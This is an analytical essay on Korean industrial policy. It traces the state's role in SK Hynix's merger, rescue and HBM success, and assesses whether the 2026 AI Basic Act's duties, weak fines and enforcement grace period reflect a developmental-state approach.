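SK Hynix came out of a government-driven merger. After the 1997 crisis, President Kim Dae-jung's government wanted the chaebol to swap businesses and cut overlapping investment. LG did not want to give up its chip company to Hyundai, but it agreed in January 1999 after officials and creditor banks threatened its credit. The state had used credit to pressure companies before, and the crisis briefly strengthened its hold over lending because it had taken over several failing banks.

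The merged company nearly collapsed soon afterward. It had large debts, partly from the merger, and memory prices crashed in 2001. Its creditors, many of them state-owned, gave it more time to repay, lent it more money and converted debt into shares. The US and the European Union treated this as a subsidy and in 2003 imposed duties of about 44 and 35 percent, respectively, on Hynix's DRAM. Japan imposed a 27 percent duty in 2006. Korea disputed the duties at the World Trade Organization, where a central issue was whether officials had "entrusted or directed" private banks to take part. A panel largely sided with Korea against the US on this point. The Appellate Body reversed the panel in 2005 but did not itself decide whether officials had directed the banks.

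The state very probably kept Hynix alive, but officials seem to have cared more about the banks and the wider economy than about the company's long-term technology. In April 2002 the creditors accepted an offer from Micron for Hynix's memory business, and the government favoured the sale, but Hynix's board voted it down. If the sale had gone through, Korea's leading HBM maker of the early 2020s would have belonged to an American competitor.

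The rescue required Hynix to shrink, and in 2004 it sold its non-memory chip business, which left it almost entirely dependent on memory. This dependence may later have made it keener than Samsung to find a premium memory product, though that is hard to prove. The creditors stayed in control until 2012, when SK Telecom bought a controlling stake for about 3.4 trillion won.

There is much less evidence that the state helped with HBM. HBM had already been on sale for four years by the time of the 2019 strategy, but officials made processing-in-memory their main priority in memory research. Samsung and SK Hynix both built processing-in-memory chips, but neither firm had made them a major business by the time HBM took off. The K-Semiconductor Belt's 2021 tax credits supported investment in chips of all kinds. These plans therefore give little reason to think that officials singled out HBM before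 it succeeded.

The credits may still have helped, but probably not when SK Hynix most needed help. The company made heavy losses in 2023, and a tax credit is worth little to a company until it has profits to tax. The state's help with land, water and power matters more for future factories. Yeoju, a city near the planned Yongin cluster, held up a water pipeline for SK Hynix until the central government brokered a deal in late 2022. But the first Yongin factory has yet to open, so this help can't explain the lead SK Hynix gained at its older sites.

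The firms' own spending now far exceeds the state's. In the first nine months of 2026, Samsung invested 52.8 trillion won in chip facilities and, across the whole company, spent 41.8 trillion on research and development (Park Ji-eun, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*). The government's proposed special account for the entire chip industry in 2027 is 2.6 trillion. SK Hynix had 98.7 trillion won more in cash than in debt at the end of September (Yang Liang, 2026, *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*). The state no longer has much to offer these firms financially, though these figures can't show how hard it was to pay for HBM in the 2010s.

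A subtler claim is that the state shaped companies' preferences. Woo (2024), in *The emergence of a post-developmental state in variegated capitalism*, argues that firms which grew up under the developmental state still prefer to make things in-house, which protects domestic industry and promotes exports. Samsung's HBM4 fits this argument well, since Samsung makes both the DRAM and the base die. But SK Hynix, which led the market through the first years of the AI boom, is a poor fit. It developed the first HBM with an American customer, and the base dies for its HBM4 come from TSMC in Taiwan. A preference for in-house production therefore can't explain how Korea got ahead.

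The state's contribution was therefore mostly indirect. It helped create experienced memory makers and kept one of them in business through a crisis that might have closed it. SK Hynix then took a risk on HBM that Samsung partly backed away from, and customers decided which company was right. The joint DRAM projects and the merger support classing Korea as a developmental state, but HBM is weak evidence that it still is one.

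### What the government gets from it

The state's most obvious gain is tax revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026), and SK hynix (2026) reported 83.3 trillion. At Korea's top corporate tax rate of 25 percent, the tax on one quarter's profits would be nearly 48 trillion won. The actual amount will differ because of credits, deductions, foreign taxes and other gains and losses, but even half the estimate would be more than twice MSIT's AI budget for all of 2027.

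HBM also gives Korea some bargaining power with Washington, since American companies can't build enough AI processors without Korean memory. Under the trade terms the two governments published in November 2025, the US said it intended to give Korean chips tariff treatment no worse than in any later deal with an exporter of comparable size, which in practice meant Taiwan. Korea's chip industry was presumably one reason for this offer, but Korea also promised to invest $350 billion in the US, so it's difficult to separate the influence of the chips from that of the investment. Even so, in January 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that memory makers could build in America or face a 100 percent tariff.

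The leverage is limited because using it would badly hurt Korea. Chips are half of its exports, and its own AI plans depend on processors from Nvidia. The companies also make their own deals with American customers, and their interests can differ from the government's. A new factory in the US might spare Samsung a tariff but take investment away from Gyeonggi Province.

The US can also restrict where Korean chips are sold. Since the end of 2024, its export controls have covered HBM sold to China, including HBM made in Korea, because the factories use American technology. In 2025 the US withdrew the standing permission that let SK Hynix and Samsung bring American equipment into their memory plants in China, and moved to annual approvals for 2026. Ordinary memory is under looser rules, and China remains a huge customer. In November 2026, Korea exported $30.6 billion in goods of all kinds to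 China and $26.2 billion to the US, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026).

Dependence on a few buyers is a problem for HBM, but less of one for Samsung and SK Hynix as a whole. Changes to Nvidia's schedule for Rubin affected how much HBM4 both companies could sell in 2026. Yet Samsung's five largest customers account for only about 24 percent of its sales, and Nvidia isn't one of them. For now, sellers have more bargaining power than buyers. SK Hynix's customers want more than twice what it can supply, and its long-term agreements include deposits. These agreements will help in a downturn, but the more serious risk is that the big cloud companies all cut their spending at once, which would reduce demand for both HBM and ordinary memory.

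The government has little control over the spending plans of the two firms' customers, and even less over the firms themselves, since it can't easily refuse them anything they need. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026 (Nam 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). That is more than ten times MSIT's AI budget for 2027.

Officials can still bargain by granting or withholding permission. In December 2025 the government proposed relaxing the ownership rules for holding companies to make it easier for SK Hynix to raise outside money for new factories. In return, it wanted investment outside the capital region and approval by the competition authority. This is a form of reciprocity, but it works best when a company is short of money, and within a year SK Hynix had almost 100 trillion won to spare.

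## What the AI Basic Act promotes, requires and leaves out

The AI Basic Act applies to every company that sells AI in Korea, including those wealthy enough not to need government loans. The argument that the Act puts promotion first is strong, but the argument that it does so because of the developmental state is weaker.

### How 19 bills became one Act

The 2019 strategy had outlined a general AI law, but the National Assembly needed two attempts to pass one. In February 2023 a subcommittee approved a bill that would have written "approval first, regulation later" into law. That July the National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, asked the Assembly to delete the principle. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

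Members of the next Assembly introduced 19 AI bills, and its science committee merged them into one. Choi Kyoungjin stresses in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the merged bill had overwhelming support from both main parties during a political crisis. The Assembly passed it by 260 votes to 1, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon over his declaration of martial law. The final Act omits the "approval first" principle, and this omission is slight evidence against the developmental reading.

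### Support for industry

The Act's purposes, set out in Article 1, are to protect human rights and dignity, improve the quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness. Its chapter on industry covers subjects including research, standards, training data, startups, specialists, overseas expansion, industrial clusters and data centres. The chapter originally had 14 articles, numbered 13 to 26. It now has 17, according to the amended text published by KLRI (2026), the state institute that translates Korean statutes. One of the new articles covers help with the cost of using AI products, and the other two cover research institutes.

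Most of these articles allow the government to help companies but don't require it to spend any particular amount. They also don't make the help conditional on performance, so the Act adds nothing to the evidence on reciprocity. Any discipline has to come from individual programmes such as the foundation model competition.

Articles 27 to 30, on ethics and trust, encourage good practice without requiring it. Article 27 allows the government to publish ethics principles, which it did in August 2026. In *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026), experts said the principles were more like a broad declaration of values than enforceable rules.

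### The duties

Articles 31 to 36 apply to "AI business operators", which are firms that develop and supply AI or build products on someone else's AI. A shop that connects an outside language model to its customer chatbot is an operator, as the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*. A firm does not become an operator just because its staff use a chatbot to summarise internal documents. The Act does not cover defence or national security.

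| Article | What operators must do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI | Binding, with a direct fine |
| 31 | Label AI-generated output, more clearly if it could pass for real | Binding, with a fine only for disobeying an order |
| 32 | For the largest models, assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents and report to MSIT | Binding, with a fine only for disobeying an order |
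| 33 | Check in advance whether a product is high-impact AI | Binding, with no penalty of its own |
| 34 | For high-impact AI, manage risks, explain results, protect users, have people supervise and keep records | Binding, with a fine only for disobeying an order |
| 35 | Assess the effect of high-impact AI on fundamental rights | Operators only have to "endeavour" to do it |
| 36 | Appoint a representative in Korea (large foreign firms) | Binding, with a direct fine |

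MSIT can fine a company directly only for failing to give advance notice or appoint a representative. For most other violations, it must first order the company to stop or correct them, and can fine it only if the company disobeys. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $22,000.

The enforcement decree applies Article 32 to models trained with at least 10^26 calculations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight for each token of text. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, calculations. That is enough for EU law to presume a systemic risk, but only about an eighth of the Korean threshold. Article 32 applies only if the model is also among the most advanced and poses a serious risk. When the Act took effect, officials acknowledged that no model in the world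 met all the conditions.

The biggest American models have probably passed the computing threshold by now. The models in Korea's competition are very likely well below it, since a thousand or so processors can't do that many calculations in six months. The 10,000 processors the government plans to buy in 2027 could be enough to train a Korean model that passes it.

The Act defines high-impact AI as systems that can significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and that also operate in a listed field. The fields listed in CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear safety, transport, biometric evidence in criminal investigations, school assessment, and decisions about jobs and loans.

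### A hiring tool, from classification to penalty

In January 2026 officials told reporters that highly autonomous self-driving vehicles were about the only existing products they would classify as high-impact AI, because a person still makes the final decision in most other uses. If a software company sells a bank a tool that scores job applicants from their CVs and recorded interviews, the tool might therefore fall outside the category, even though hiring is on the Act's list.

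Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, doubts that having a human make the decision is enough to settle whether an AI tool is high-impact. At a seminar that Kim Dong-won (2026) covers in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, Kang argued that one would have to find out how much the AI's score influenced the result, and that the Act needs clearer criteria for this. If the software company can't tell whether its tool is high-impact, it can ask MSIT to confirm.

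If the tool is high-impact, the software company has to tell the bank that it uses AI and carry out the duties in Article 34. Under the ministry's interpretation, the bank is a "user" and has no such duties. The applicant is an "affected person", who under Article 3 should be able to get a clear explanation of the main criteria behind a decision. That is a general principle, and the Act sets no fine for violating it.

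Suppose the software company never manages the tool's risks, and the tool marks down older women. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that during the grace period, MSIT will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. Discrimination in hiring could qualify. MSIT could order the company to fix the tool. If the company refused, the law would allow a fine of up to 30 million won, but the ministry has promised not to impose fines for now.

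None of this helps the rejected applicant. She can sue for damages or turn to Korea's privacy law, which lets people demand an explanation of a fully automated decision and sometimes refuse the decision. But if the bank's staff actually weigh the scores before deciding, the decision isn't fully automated, and she could lose the privacy law's protection. The same human involvement could also take the tool out of the high-impact category.

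The bank might also build the tool itself. Kang warned that a bank that screens borrowers with its own AI could argue that it provides them with loans, not AI, so it is not an AI business operator and need not tell applicants about the AI. Kang didn't claim that this reading was correct, but said the law should rule it out.

### Is the Act promotion-first?

The Act has 17 articles of support and six of duties. This is weak evidence that it favours industry, because one duty can cost a company more than ten articles of optional help are worth. Korean framework acts also tend to consist of plans, committees and support for a particular field, so the chapter of duties is more unusual than the support.

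The absence of banned uses matters more. The EU's AI Act prohibits several practices outright, including social scoring and building facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet. It also forbids employers to use AI to infer the emotions of staff or job applicants, except for medical or safety reasons. If the hiring tool judged applicants' moods from their faces, it would be illegal in the EU, while in Korea it would at most be classed as high-impact. Other Korean laws punish particular misuses of AI, such as sexual deepfakes and deepfakes of candidates shortly before an election, but they don't keep a type of product off the market, as a precautionary law sometimes would.

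The EU's fines are far larger than Korea's. The EU can fine a large company up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice, and 15 million euros or 3 percent for most other violations. For a company with sales of 1 trillion won, 3 percent is 30 billion won, a thousand times the Korean maximum of 30 million won. The Korean maximum may even be lower than the cost of compliance. Song Tae-seop (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, cites an estimate of 29,300 euros a year, or roughly 45 million won, for each high-risk system under EU law. Korea's duties are lighter and so probably cheaper to meet, and companies also have their reputations to consider, but a fine about as large as the cost of compliance won't deter many companies.

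Timing gives a more mixed result. The support and the duties took effect on the same day, and only the fines were delayed. The EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Korean vendors of hiring tools have therefore had legal duties since January 2026 that their European competitors do not yet have. In August 2026, however, the EU gained the power to enforce its rules on transparency and general-purpose models, as Lee Na-yeon and Nam Hyuk-woo (2026) report in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*.

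The Act is promotion-first mainly because its protections are badly enforced. It also imposes duties that many rich countries have so far avoided, so it is more than an industry law.

### Too weak or too strict?

MSIT defends the Act as the minimum necessary regulation. Korea has few AI companies that can compete abroad, no one knows yet which harms will be serious, and the government can tighten the rules later. A year without fines also gives companies time to learn what the law requires. Shim Jae-min (2026) reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* that Amazon's cloud business regards this lenient first year as a model for other countries, although the company has an interest in lenient enforcement because the Act regulates it. The weakness in the ministry's position is that the Act gives little help to people who are harmed while the government waits.

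The main complaint of Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, and other civil society groups is that the "users" whom the Act protects are often hospitals, banks and public bodies, while the patients and borrowers affected by the AI get much less protection. They also object to the lack of bans and to the loophole for human involvement. The Human Rights Commission criticised the decree for defining high-impact AI unclearly and leaving gaps in protection for the people at most risk.

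The privacy, labour and consumer laws still apply, but they leave gaps, as the hiring example shows. The Assembly could have drawn on a bill from its previous term, described in Digital Policy Alert's *Korea*, which would have given people the right to an explanation and the right to object, and set up a committee to mediate disputes over AI. Chung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service agrees that the Act deals poorly with compensation, but at the seminar where Kang spoke he warned against adding rules before assessing their cost.

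*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, objects to the law's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". It argues that the law should cover only systems that create new governance problems. One trigger, the amount of computing used in training, is a crude measure of danger, but Korea's threshold is high enough that it imposes little burden in practice.

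Startups complain, with more reason, that they can't tell what the Act requires. In a December 2025 survey of 101 AI startups by Startup Alliance, a support organisation, 98 percent had no proper plan for complying. By September 2026 the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency duties, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (Cho Byeo-ri, 2026).

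Large companies are also unhappy with the law. Their main lobby, the Federation of Korean Industries, asked for 19 changes in October 2026. Park Dong-hae (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의*, reports that one complaint was that AI used only inside a company must follow the same rules as AI sold to customers. Kang has almost the opposite worry, that in-house AI might escape the law. Both concerns are reasonable because the text doesn't make clear whom it covers. Clearer definitions would help both businesses and the people AI affects, though the two sides would disagree about what the definitions should be.

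### Amendments and the end of the grace period

The amendments so far have mostly been about promotion. In December 2025 the Assembly passed one that enlarged the presidential AI committee, defined training data and gave AI research institutes a legal basis (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*). Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy, and the Act has provided support for groups who have trouble using AI (Edaily 2026, *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*). In October, MSIT announced an amendment that requires government-funded projects to share their training data on the AI Hub, a public platform (Lee Kyung-tae 2026, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*).

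The pending bills are more protective. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine bills that lawmakers introduced between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security, and another would make companies limit in advance what their AI agents may do. A third would extend the high-impact category beyond hiring to decisions about assigning and managing workers. By contrast, one bill would exempt minor uses such as colour correction from labelling, and another would write into law that companies may train AI on data that isn't personal.

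The presidential committee's November 2026 principles make new duties for companies less likely. The committee does want a separate law for defence and national security, and Kim Dong-won notes that it also left room for separate laws that industry needs quickly, such as one for data centres. The committee is therefore more willing to legislate early to support competitiveness than to prevent misuse.

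Fines may not begin in January 2027. When the Ministry of Science and ICT published the draft decree in November 2025, it promised a grace period of at least one year. The suspension therefore can't end before 22 January 2027, but the ministry set no latest date. The ministry is also still revising its guidelines on high-impact AI. It hopes to finish in January 2027 but has allowed itself until the middle of that year, according to Seoul Shinmun's *"AI 늦출 여유 없다"…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). Fining companies for breaking rules that the ministry was still explaining would be awkward, so an extension seems more likely than not, at least for high-impact AI.

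### Did the developmental state shape the Act?

Lobbying is a rival explanation. The American trade association CCIA (2025) asked MSIT to recognise other countries' transparency rules so that companies wouldn't have to adapt the same notices for each country. Korean firms lobbied too, and would probably have wanted the grace period. But the Federation of Korean Industries wouldn't have needed 19 more changes if business had written the law. Lobbying is also hard to distinguish from embedded autonomy, since either could produce a law that gives firms only part of what they asked for.

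US trade pressure is a weaker explanation for the small fines and the grace period. The Assembly settled on the fines before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The ministry planned the grace period during that year's trade talks, and in November Korea promised that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies. US pressure may therefore have encouraged the grace period, but Korean startups wanted one anyway.

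A more serious rival explanation is that governments in general have turned to lighter rules. Britain, which has no developmental past of the Korean kind, chose a "pro-innovation" approach in 2023 that gave regulators no new powers. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because it feared for its competitiveness. A country evidently doesn't need Korea's history to put AI companies' interests first. Japan's AI law of May 2025 contains no fines and relies on guidance and voluntary cooperation, but it fits either explanation because Japan was Johnson's original developmental state. Korea has imposed more binding duties than Britain or Japan, the opposite of what one would expect if its history were the main cause.

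Korea's privacy law also shows that the legislature doesn't always put growth first. Since September 2026, the privacy regulator has been able to fine a company up to 10 percent of its turnover for the worst violations, such as a single incident that affects at least 10 million people, according to CyberEyeQ's *South Korea PIPA Takes Effect* (2026). One explanation for the heavy fines is that huge data leaks had already happened in Korea, while the harms of AI were still mostly predictions. Another is that an independent commission enforces the privacy law, whereas the AI Basic Act is the responsibility of a ministry whose main job is to build the industry.

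The best evidence for the developmental explanation is what MSIT did after the Assembly voted. It drafted a decree with a threshold that no model met, treated employers and hospitals as users, and suspended the fines. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026) says the ministry "recalibrated" the Act through rulemaking. So the same officials who set Korea's AI priorities also softened particular protections.

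In September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development, the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that Korea had no room to slow down. Ahn Se-jun (2026) quotes him in *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"* as arguing that slowing down is quite different for a country still catching up than for one already ahead. He also said that AI needs working brakes. Park's planners would have recognised the argument about catching up, but a British or French minister could make it today about the United States and China.
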